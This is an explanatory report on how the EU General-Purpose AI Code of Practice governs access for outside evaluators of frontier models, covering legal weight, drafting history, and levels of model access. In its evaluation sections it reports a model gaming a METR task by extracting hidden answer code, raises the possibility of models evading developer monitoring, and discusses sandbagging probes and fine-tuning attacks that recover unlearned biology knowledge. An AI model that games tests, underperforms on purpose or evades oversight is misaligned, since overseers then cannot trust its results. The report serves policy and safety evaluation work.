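# External evaluator access under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

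## What is the Code of Practice, and whom does it bind?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), dated 10 July 2025, is a voluntary European Union document that sets out how developers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has separate rules for the models underneath products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable of those models. Developers who sign that chapter commit, among other things, to have independent outsiders evaluate their models before release and to give outsiders free access to them afterwards. Both commitments have exceptions.

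### Which models the rules cover

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. A smaller class of these models has systemic risk, which means a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products that use the model. Capabilities count as high-impact when they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the best models improve.

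artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, a reprint of the classification rule on a reference website, contains two routes into the class. A model enters it if technical evaluation, including benchmarks, shows high-impact capabilities. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also place a model there by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

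The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers). A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, where parameters are the numbers a model learns and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. On that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters crosses the threshold after training on roughly 17 trillion tokens. The threshold is a fixed number, but the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, and the Commission must adjust the threshold when technical change makes that necessary.

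A provider, the Act's word for a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market, has four duties under Article 55(1). According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
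- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties are law for every provider in the class, but they are very short. Recital 114 in the Act's preamble (reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) adds that providers should evaluate a model, particularly before it first reaches the market. Article 55(1) leaves open how much testing is enough, which dangers to test for, and who should do the testing.

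### What the Code adds, and its legal weight

The Code is meant to fill in that detail. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model developers, academics, rightsholders and civil society organisations. Nine of the experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, are credited on the Safety and Security chapter.

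The other two chapters cover transparency and copyright. As the European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they are relevant to all providers of general-purpose models, who have duties under Article 53 of the Act, while the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models fall under Article 55.

The Safety and Security chapter is by far the longest, with ten commitments, while the other chapters have one each. A signatory first writes a Framework, a standing document on how it will assess and limit systemic risk. For each model, it then identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and adds safeguards if they are not. These risks always include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of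 people's beliefs or behaviour. The signatory reports the results to the AI Office in a Model Report by the time it releases the model.

On 1 August 2025 the Commission published an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, as the digital-policy project CADE reported in *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The AI Board, which brings together the member states, also judged the Code adequate. Providers can therefore use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but it is not binding.

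Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a European harmonised standard exists. Providers who follow that standard will then have a presumption of conformity, which means they count as compliant as far as the standard covers the duty. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

The Code carries no such presumption. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states in the chapter's objectives that "adherence to the Code does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A year later, the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, likewise described codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". The regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through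 an implementing act, a binding decision. The Commission must now assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publish that assessment.

The Code is not legally binding, but the Act binds every provider of a model in the class, whether or not it has signed the Code. A company that signs chooses the Code as the standard by which the AI Office will judge its compliance, and in return the Commission offers a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. A company can also sign a single chapter, as Elon Musk's xAI did with Safety and Security.

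A signatory that refuses access to outside evaluators has broken a commitment under the Code. It may not have broken Article 55(1), because it could in principle show that it evaluated its model well enough by other means. For a company that never signed, the only question is whether it has broken Article 55(1).

### The dates, and whether they moved

The obligations for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, about three weeks after the Code appeared, but the AI Office had no power to enforce them for the first year. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes that year as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office, before it gained the power on 2 August 2026 to request information, demand access to models and have models recalled. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August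 2027 to bring them into compliance.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, moved none of these dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the AI Office's powers were due to begin. It extended deadlines for "high-risk AI systems", a different category with a confusingly similar name. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, calls these extensions the most significant change for most businesses. The category covers uses of AI in areas such as employment, education and medical devices, and its main rules now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

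The amended Articles 111 and 113, reproduced in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, still apply the chapter on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, and from 2 August 2027 for older models. Article 101, on fines for providers of general-purpose models, applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Enforcement began on schedule. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026.

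### Why outsiders test models, and what they need to see

The company that builds a model also runs most of the tests on it, and under the Code the same company decides whether the results make release acceptable, a decision that affects its income and reputation. An outside evaluator has less reason to stop looking for problems early, and may know things that the developer's staff do not, for instance about pathogens or attacks on power grids. A second team can also catch mistakes, such as a software bug that makes a model look less capable than it is. The Code reflects some of this reasoning. It lists reproduction by independent third parties as one way to show that a result is reliable, and a signatory that cannot find qualified outsiders must consider that their absence may add uncertainty to its risk assessment. Still, an outsider who has only a week and a chat interface may well learn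 less than the developer's own team. How much an evaluator can learn depends heavily on their access, which has roughly five levels.

- Through the ordinary interface, an evaluator sends prompts and reads answers as any customer does. If the model refuses to help with a nerve agent, the evaluator cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has only learned to refuse.
- A helpful-only version is the same model without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. It gives an idea of what the model could do for someone who gets round the safeguards.
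- The chain-of-thought is the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer, which some developers hide from customers. It can contain signs that the model recognised a test and underperformed on purpose. It is imperfect evidence, since the written reasoning does not always match how the model reached its answer.
- Internal signals are numbers from inside the model. Logits are the raw scores it assigns to each possible next token. Activations are the intermediate values in the network as it processes a text. Gradients measure how much an output would change after a tiny change to the model's parameters or its input, which helps a tester search for prompts that defeat the safeguards.
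- The weights, another name for the parameters, are the model itself. An evaluator who holds them can compute all the internal signals and can also retrain the model, for example to find out how cheaply an attacker could strip out its safeguards. A thief who obtains them has the model too, which makes this the access that developers guard most closely.

Deeper access, such as access to a model's logits, can help an evaluator detect rare dangerous answers. Logits are the scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ that a model gives to the possible next tokens. The model converts them into probabilities with the formula $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$ and then usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that a dangerous answer depends on one token with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If a million customers each sent the same prompt, about a thousand would receive the dangerous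 answer. Yet an evaluator who collects 100 answers through the ordinary interface has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it ($1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 0.095$). With the logits, the evaluator can calculate the token's probability from a single run.

### Two commitments with nearly the same number

The Code contains two separate commitments on outside evaluators, one in Appendix 3.5 and the other in Measure 3.5. People often confuse them because they have the same number.

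Appendix 3.5 contains the commitment to pre-market evaluation. In addition to running its own tests, a signatory must ensure that qualified independent external evaluators test the model during the full risk assessment before release. The term "pre-market" is slightly too narrow because, as the artificialintelligenceact.eu overview notes, signatories must repeat the full assessment when the grounds for accepting the risk are no longer valid or the model's use changes substantially. They need not redo the parts that are still appropriate.

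Measure 3.5, titled "Post-market monitoring", contains the commitment to post-market access. Once a model is on the market, the signatory must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to the chain-of-thought of both where it is available. This commitment covers only access, so the signatory meets it even if no evaluator ever runs a test.

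| | Pre-market evaluation | Post-market access |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the Code | Appendix 3.5, which Measure 3.2 brings into play | Measure 3.5 |
| Period | Before release, and again with any new full assessment | From release until the model's retirement |
| What the signatory owes | An evaluation by outsiders | Free access for outsiders |
| How evaluators come in | The signatory appoints them | They apply under published criteria |
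| Helpful-only version and chain-of-thought | Where appropriate | Yes, if they exist |
| Logits, activations, gradients | Where appropriate | Not on the list |
| Exemptions | A similarly safe or safer model, or a failed search for qualified evaluators | A similarly safe or safer model |

A "similarly safe or safer model" is one that the signatory judges to pose no materially greater risk than a reference model already accepted as safe. Neither commitment lists the model's weights among the things an evaluator must receive, but Samwald and colleagues allow a signatory to provide post-market access by publishing them for anyone to download, through an API, on its premises, or on hardware it supplies.

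The timing gives the two groups of evaluators different kinds of influence. Those who work before release can affect whether the model is released, and the signatory must describe in its Model Report whether and how their input informed that decision. Evaluators with post-market access cannot affect that decision, but they examine the version people are using and have no release deadline. The signatory may have to revisit its judgement that the risk is acceptable because of what they find.

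## How did outside evaluation get into the Code?

No article of the AI Act expressly requires a developer to have outsiders test its model. The independent experts who wrote the Code put that requirement into their first draft and kept it through two more drafts and the final edit. They did change which models it covered and what a developer could do if it found no suitable evaluator.

The Code was drafted quickly. According to the European Commission, the first draft appeared on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December. The third followed in March 2025. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the survey on the first draft drew 354, and the survey on the second drew 336, as Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025) report in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

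### Four versions of the commitment

| | First draft (Nov 2024) | Second draft (Dec 2024) | Third draft (Mar 2025) | Final text (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording on testing before release | "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" | "qualified external assessors conduct relevant parts of risk assessment" | "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", by independent external assessors | "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" |
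| When it applies | All models with systemic risk | The model may add risk, or the developer lacks expertise | All identified systemic risks, unless exempt | Each systemic risk, unless exempt |
| Exempt models | None | Models shown to add no risk, if the developer has the expertise | "Safely derived" models; similarly safe or safer models | Similarly safe or safer models |
| If the search for evaluators fails | No provision | The developer relies on its own assessment and explains why | The developer counts the gap as added uncertainty | The same |
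| Role of the AI Office | Possible tester | Possible tester; may recognise assessors | May recognise assessors | May support smaller companies |
| Protection for testers after release | Suggested as an example | "Safe harbour regime" | Safe harbour with four conditions | No retaliation, with five conditions |

According to The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*, the first draft named the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" as possible testers. The testing was meant to give a more accurate view of the risks and to provide assurance to people outside the company. The draft had no exemptions, but it left "sufficient" and "appropriate" undefined. The drafters printed open questions beside the text, such as when outside assessment would be counterproductive and how to allow for the immaturity of the evaluation industry. They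 also suggested that developers could, after release, offer researchers access, resources and a promise not to retaliate against legitimate work, which was the earliest form of the protection for good-faith testers.

The drafters' notes in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* record that some respondents wanted stricter requirements, while others wanted the commitment to outside evaluation to be entirely voluntary. Developers in particular feared it would become a de facto system of pre-approval, and said the field of outside evaluators was still too young.

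The drafters responded by limiting the commitment to two situations. In the first, the developer could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market. In the second, it lacked the expertise or information, such as sensitive national security information, to assess a risk itself. They also added the failed-search clause, which let a developer rely on its own assessment if it had searched in good faith, found nobody qualified and explained this in its Model Report. On pre-approval, they pointed out that outside results were due only at release and that a developer was free to disagree with them.

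The second draft also introduced the "safe harbour regime", a set of rules that protects outside testers from legal or financial consequences if they act in good faith and keep to agreed limits. Its proposed targets included access within 30 days of a formal request and freedom to publish 60 days after notifying the developer. Testing after release was much less controversial than testing before release, and few respondents had objected to it in the first draft.

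Formally, the third draft reversed the default for pre-release testing by applying outside assessment to every identified risk unless the model was exempt. This made less practical difference than it appears to, because the second draft had already made developers show that a model added no risk. The third draft was weaker in one respect, because a developer that lacked the expertise to assess a risk no longer needed outside assessors if its model was similarly safe to an earlier one. The drafters also added an exemption for "safely derived" models, broadly those built from a model already accepted as safe.

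In return, Oliver and colleagues spelled out what similar safety meant. They also changed the failed-search clause so that a developer that found no evaluator had to treat the missing assessment as a source of extra risk and uncertainty when deciding whether the model was acceptable. In response to the complaint that there were too few evaluators, they postponed the start of the pre-release duty to 2 November 2025. They also confirmed that a developer could reject an evaluator who would not protect its trade secrets.

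The third draft also made the rules for testing after release more concrete. The second draft had called for "non-restrictive" access to released models, which worried developers. The third narrowed this to API access, but included versions without certain safeguards, such as helpful-only models, and required free credits for non-commercial research.

The final text by Samwald and colleagues has no separate commitment on outside evaluation. The pre-release part moved to an appendix and the post-release part to a paragraph on monitoring. The pre-release part also narrowed from "risk assessments, including model evaluations" to model evaluations alone. The third draft would have had an outsider assess the risk as a whole, but under the final text a signatory can meet the commitment with an outsider who tests the model and never examines the developer's wider reasoning about risk.

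The final text also dropped the November start date, the "safely derived" exemption and the option of using assessors recognised by the AI Office. It loosened the test for similar safety. The third draft ruled out any additional capabilities compared with the reference model, whereas the final text lets a developer disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. It also gave evaluators with post-market access the chain-of-thought. It kept the promise not to retaliate against testers, but added the condition that they must not knowingly use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public. A developer can now normally delay publication for 30 business days, up from 30 days.

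### Does the Act allow a code to require outsiders?

Microsoft made the legal case against the requirement in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper it sent to the German economics ministry on 8 April 2025, according to the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025). Microsoft argued that the Act requires developers to evaluate their models but prescribes no method, and that recital 114 explicitly lets them choose internal or external testing. It concluded that a code that makes external testing compulsory exceeds the Act.

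Microsoft proposed that the Code encourage outside assessment rather than require it, and only when three conditions were all met: the model posed additional risk, the developer lacked the expertise to assess it, and qualified assessors were available. The second draft had conditions closely resembling the first two, but it required outside assessment if either one was met. Under Microsoft's version, the Code would not encourage outside assessment for a company with a capable internal team, however dangerous its model.

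Recital 114 partly supports Microsoft. In the wording that Mishcon de Reya reprints, developers should perform the necessary evaluations, including adversarial testing, "also, as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". The "or" makes the sentence hard to read as requiring outside testing of every model. But the recital does not say that the developer chooses. "As appropriate" can also mean that the choice depends on the circumstances, in which case a code could reasonably specify when external testing is appropriate. The drafters seem to have taken this view, since they described the second draft's list of situations as in line with "our interpretation of Recital 114".

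Recitals also carry less weight than articles. In EU law they help to interpret a provision but cannot create or remove a duty, so recital 114 cannot settle the matter for either side. Microsoft had made a similar point two months earlier in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, objecting that the copyright provisions conflated recitals with enforceable obligations.

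Article 55(1)(a), the binding text, requires evaluation with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This requirement provides the best legal argument for outside testing, because if state-of-the-art evaluation now involves outsiders, a developer that relies only on its own staff falls short of the article. The Code's first recital also supports this argument, since signatories recognise there that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art".

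Article 55 requires protocols and tools to reflect the state of the art but does not specify who must use them, which weakens the argument for requiring outside evaluators. A developer's own biologists can run a state-of-the-art test of whether a model helps with pathogens. The argument is stronger where staff cannot do the work, such as when a test depends on classified knowledge of nuclear weapons, or where an accepted protocol includes replication by a second team. The second draft of the Code covered tests that depend on classified knowledge, but the third draft dropped this provision.

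Article 55 alone, then, probably does not require outside evaluation of every model. The Decoder reached much the same conclusion about the first draft and called external testing a significant tightening of the Act. Later, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a policy brief for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, noted that some experts thought the Code overstretched the Act's principles.

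Still, a voluntary code can ask for more than the law requires, since developers that object can decline to sign. Microsoft's objection was stronger in spring 2025 than it is now, because the Commission could then still have made the Code binding through an implementing act. As The Decoder observed, that could have made external testing a legal requirement. The 2026 amendments removed this power. But a company that doesn't sign has to argue that it complies with the Act without agreed criteria, so it may feel pressure to accept commitments that the Act does not contain.

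### What companies and think tanks asked for

Microsoft's practical objections had more success than its legal one. It argued that the science of evaluation was young, expert assessors were few, and there were no settled criteria for judging whether an outside test was valid. Its paper on the second draft also objected to the time, engineering support and computing budgets that developers would have to give evaluators, and to "non-restrictive" access. The drafters dropped that phrase and made the failed-search clause more detailed, but kept the commitment to adequate time and resources. Other industry complaints were more general. In an open letter covered by Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*, twelve digital associations called the third draft encouraging but still insufficient, and criticised its reporting obligations.

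The think tank interface wanted a stricter rule. Its position statement on the third draft, *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), argued that companies which alone test their own models both set the test and grade the result. Evaluators of AI models have a lot of discretion over method, and so more room to bias the result. The statement pointed out that EU law already requires independent checks on syringes and boilers, and yearly outside audits of very large online platforms, even though the market for those audits was also young. It also argued that small European companies that build on a large developer's model usually cannot negotiate its terms or demand proof of safety, and that an independent assessment would give them some proof.

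Soder and Oueslati made three recommendations, and the final Code reflects only the first, in part.

- **Outside assessment by default.** The only exemption would be for a developer that had searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor. This would have phased the duty in without a start date, since the exemption would come up less often as more evaluators entered the market. The final Code does make outside evaluation the default, and its example of a proper search, a public call open for 20 business days, is four working weeks, up from two weeks in the third draft. But it kept the exemption for similarly safe or safer models, which interface's rule would have excluded.
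- **Accreditation by the AI Office.** The Office would run a scheme to check evaluators' competence, independence and integrity, so that developers could trust them with sensitive information. The Code moved in the opposite direction when it dropped the recognised assessors of the earlier drafts. Each signatory now judges for itself whether an evaluator qualifies.
- **Public money and public testers.** The EU and its member states would support the market through grants and competitions, and consider building government evaluation bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute. A code for developers could hardly commit governments to this. It offers smaller signatories the chance to ask the AI Office for support, which the Office "may provide".

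Other researchers were more concerned with the depth of access. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argued that to find hidden risks, evaluators need to examine a model's internals as well as question it through an ordinary interface. The second draft had already committed signatories to work towards "grey- and white-box access", meaning partial or full access to those internals. Microsoft asked the drafters to replace the third draft's emphasis on such access with more flexible forms of collaboration, such as outside contributions to tests that the company runs itself. The final text still lists internal signals among the things evaluators may receive before release, but only "as appropriate".

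Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, another think tank, doubted that the Code would achieve much. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, he warned that the role of external evaluations remained unclear and that the Code could legitimise what companies were already doing.

Pressure on the drafters increased towards the end. Torchio and Goodger describe companies repeatedly threatening not to sign and the US administration trying to influence the text. The drafters kept outside evaluation in the final version but removed the third draft's separate commitment on protecting whistleblowers. They also removed the extra check of whether a developer's Framework was adequate for each new model. Microsoft had criticised this check as overlapping with other measures.

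## What must outside evaluators be given before a model is released?

Appendix 3.5 of the Code commits signatories to giving outside evaluators "adequate access, information, time, and other resources" before a model's release. Appendix 3.4 gives the details and applies to every team that evaluates the model, including the developer's own. Outside evaluators should therefore receive the same kinds of support as staff, although the Code does not guarantee them the same amount.

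### Access to the model

The access in Appendix 3.4 includes, "as appropriate", the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its chain-of-thought, and its logits, activations and gradients.

For tests of dangerous knowledge, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards is probably the most important thing to give evaluators, because refusals can hide what a model knows. If refusals count as zero, a model that refuses 90 per cent of the questions and answers 70 per cent of the rest correctly scores only 7 per cent. The evaluator can count only the answered questions, but then the estimate rests on a tenth of the test, probably the less dangerous questions. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, found that Claude Opus 4 refused over 90 per cent of the organisation's questions on high-risk human pathogens. On the few it answered, it did better than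 a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

A helpful-only version largely removes this problem. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a second reason to use one, which is that fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) easily strips out current safeguards. It concludes that a test meant to put an upper bound on risk needs a model without safeguards that suppress its capabilities.

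The chain-of-thought helps an evaluator check how a model reached its score. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to the raw chain-of-thought and a version of the model that did not refuse requests when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to estimate the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. An evaluator who saw only the final answers could easily have accepted the higher estimate as accurate.

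Activations and gradients help evaluators find what a model's text does not show. An evaluator can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations to look for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose. Gradients help evaluators find prompts that defeat the safeguards, and they also make fine-tuning possible.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much access to a model's internals can add to an evaluation. They used eight methods to make a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, forget hazardous biology. They tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or activations. The original model got 70 per cent of a multiple-choice biology test right. After the most successful forgetting method it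 got 26 per cent, about what guessing would produce. The best prompt attack raised this to 28 per cent, and the best attack on the internals to 66 per cent.

An evaluator who could only send prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Seven of the eight methods failed in much the same way. The eighth kept the score down to 36 per cent, but its model had trouble producing fluent text. The experiment used a small model deliberately trained to forget, so the gap could be quite different for a frontier model that has mainly been trained to refuse. Still, the results are also relevant to models whose weights stay secret. Fine-tuning attacks generally recovered more than the best prompt attacks, so they gave a cautious estimate of what an untried prompt attack might achieve.

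Appendix 3.4 does not list fine-tuning, but Appendix 3.2 gives it as an example of how to draw out a model's full capabilities. Outside evaluations must follow all of Appendix 3, so evaluators should be able to fine-tune the model, or have the developer do it for them, when a sound test requires it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least the ability to query a model, because the results faithfully reflect how the system behaves in practice. It also warns that overly broad access can harm a company's competitive position or help attackers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) argues that queries alone are not enough. These positions are compatible. Queries to the finished product show whether its safeguards hold, and deeper access shows what happens if they fail, so a developer deciding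 on release needs the results of both.

### Information about the model

Appendix 3.4 also covers the model's specification, including the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). If those instructions rule out a topic, the model may fail to answer a question because of them, rather than because it lacks the information.

"Relevant training data" can show an evaluator whether the model was trained on dangerous material or on the test questions. It can also show which material the developer filtered out. Princeton University's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes research showing that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of biology models after filtering, and that common techniques can recover it. An evaluator who knows what the developer filtered out can test whether that knowledge is still recoverable.

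The last two items are test sets and past evaluation results. With these, an outsider can look for gaps in the developer's testing and investigate conflicting results. Published reports are often a poor substitute. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, reports on chemical and biological tests often contain too little detail for third parties to judge the tests' quality.

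All these items concern the model rather than the company's conduct. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would also give auditors incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs. Such records matter particularly for the risk of losing control of a model. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly obvious misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would catch worse misbehaviour. If later models behave better, they may just have learned to evade OpenAI's monitoring. METR said that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems. Appendix 3.4 does not mention these records, but the Code's list is open-ended, so a developer may share them. Embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the company almost like employees, is one way to get access to them.

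### Time, computing power and people

Evaluators must have enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods.

Developers have often allowed much less time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and again with Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for six weekdays, from 2 to 9 April 2026. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they lack the time to build new tests or repeat failed ones.

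A developer could argue that a week of access is compatible with the Code, since the 20 days also cover design and analysis, which evaluators can partly do without the model. This reading is weak for new tests, which evaluators have to debug on the model itself. A better objection to long evaluations is that a model may change a good deal in its last month of development, so the tested version differs from the released one. Giving evaluators the later versions as they appear would help.

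Computing budgets must allow for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. Repeats matter because a model can fail a task several times and then succeed. If it fails all of $n$ independent attempts, an evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its success rate is below $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. After 10 failures the bound is about 26 per cent, and it takes about 300 failures to bring it down to 1 per cent. Access to logits can reduce the number of runs needed, at least on tests with short answers.

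The Code also requires adequate staffing and engineering support. For staffing, a signatory may rely on the evaluators' assurance that they have enough people. Engineering support includes help finding software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. During the GPT-5.5 test, SecureBio saw the model reason well about biology but lose marks for simple mistakes, such as wrong indentation in a Python script. An engineer who reads the transcripts can tell this kind of failure from a lack of ability.

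For evaluators who have to manage with less, France's national AI evaluation institute advises working out first which results would change a decision, starting with light tests, and stating the limits of the work clearly. The advice comes from a guidance note summarised in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### How much the developer decides

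Appendix 3.4 combines firm duties with a lot of room for judgement.

| | Firm | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Enough for the evaluation | Which versions and internal signals are appropriate |
| Information | Some information about the model | Which training data, test sets and results suit the risk and the method |
| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse tests | Whether a given test needs the full 20 business days |
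| Computing power and engineering | Enough for long runs, repeats and bug fixing | The amount |
| Evaluators' inputs and outputs | No storage or analysis without express permission | How the developer obtains permission |

The developer makes these judgements first, but it cannot choose whatever is convenient. The glossary by Samwald and colleagues does not define "adequate", but it defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. If a sound test of a particular danger requires gradients, access to them is therefore appropriate, even if the developer would prefer to withhold them. The developer must weigh the security risks of deeper access, but it must also put suitable protections in place, which implies that it should respond to a risk first by protecting against it.

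More concretely, Appendix 3.2 requires evaluations to draw out at least as much from the model as the relevant attackers could, and to use techniques that are at least state of the art. If customers can fine-tune a model through the developer's service, attackers can too, so an evaluation without fine-tuning would not meet the first requirement.

The weak point is "best practice", one of the standards that can count as appropriate, because the glossary defines it as the methods that developers of these models accept as the best. If they all gave outside evaluators a week of access through a chat window, and sincerely considered this the best method, it would be best practice. "State of the art" is a better safeguard because it refers to the forefront of research, governance and technology, which does not depend on agreement among developers.

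### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues tried to make "appropriate" more specific. They reviewed published evaluations and earlier research and proposed three levels of access, each including everything in the level before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries, chain-of-thought, helpful-only version, safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, log-probabilities, sampling settings | Full access to activations, gradients and logits, and freer fine-tuning |
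| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, brief statements on internal tests, details of safeguards | Methods behind the internal results, settings used when the model runs | Detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the results |
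| Matching standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

(Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible tokens.)

They consider AL1 the minimum that the Code allows. They include the helpful-only version and the chain-of-thought at this level because Measure 3.5 already requires both after release, and providing them a few weeks earlier probably costs about the same and is about as risky. The argument is reasonable, though a developer could reply that the drafters wrote "as appropriate" into the pre-release list and left it out of the post-release list.

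AL1 is probably too low for a new frontier model. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art methods for drawing out capabilities, and Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning, which starts at AL2, among those methods. They caution that following best practice, or even the state of the art, may not be enough to comply.

Their main recommendation is AL2, which they say developers could adopt now. OpenAI had already offered fine-tuning on custom data and access to log-probabilities, though not as a single package for evaluators. This access carries security risks, since log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, but they argue that controlled interfaces and confidentiality agreements can contain those risks. AL3 is further off, and they found no case of outside evaluators working with full access to a closed model. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a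 chip where evaluators could run tests without seeing the weights, may eventually help. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models outside production.

Charnock and colleagues also argue that one kind of access cannot replace another. An evaluator with a full description of the training data may still miss a hidden backdoor without access to the model's internals, and even full access to the internals is of little use if the evaluator has only a week.

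The proposal is based on other people's experiments and on what companies have published. Developers may have given evaluators more in private, and if so, the proposal's levels understate current practice. The AI Office is also free to interpret "appropriate" differently.

### Keeping test data from the developer

Under Appendix 3.5, a signatory may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' express permission. Evaluators usually reach the model through the signatory's servers, so without this rule the signatory could keep a copy of every test question they enter.

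If the questions then end up in training data, the next model can score well from memory, or learn to refuse those prompts while still answering similar ones. In both cases the test no longer measures what it was built to measure, and good tests are hard to replace. A developer that watches a test as it runs could also fix only the faults the evaluator is about to find.

SecureBio takes its own precautions. It keeps some questions entirely private and checks whether models do worse on them than on the rest, which would suggest that the others have leaked. It puts canary strings (unique pieces of marker text) in its files so that it can search for leaked copies. It withholds solutions to its private tests from developers, reports only overall scores, and prohibits training on any part of its tests. These measures protect the evaluator even if a developer breaks the rule, which matters because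 an outsider can hardly see what a company logs.

The rule is stricter than the one for testing after release, which lets a signatory look at results to assess and reduce risk. It can cause difficulty when engineers need the logs to help fix a bug, or when a developer wants to watch for misuse of a helpful-only version. In these cases the evaluator can give permission for a limited purpose. However, Appendix 3.5 does not prevent a developer from requiring broad permission as a condition of access, and an evaluator that needs the contract may find this hard to refuse.

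### A worked example: evading DNA screening

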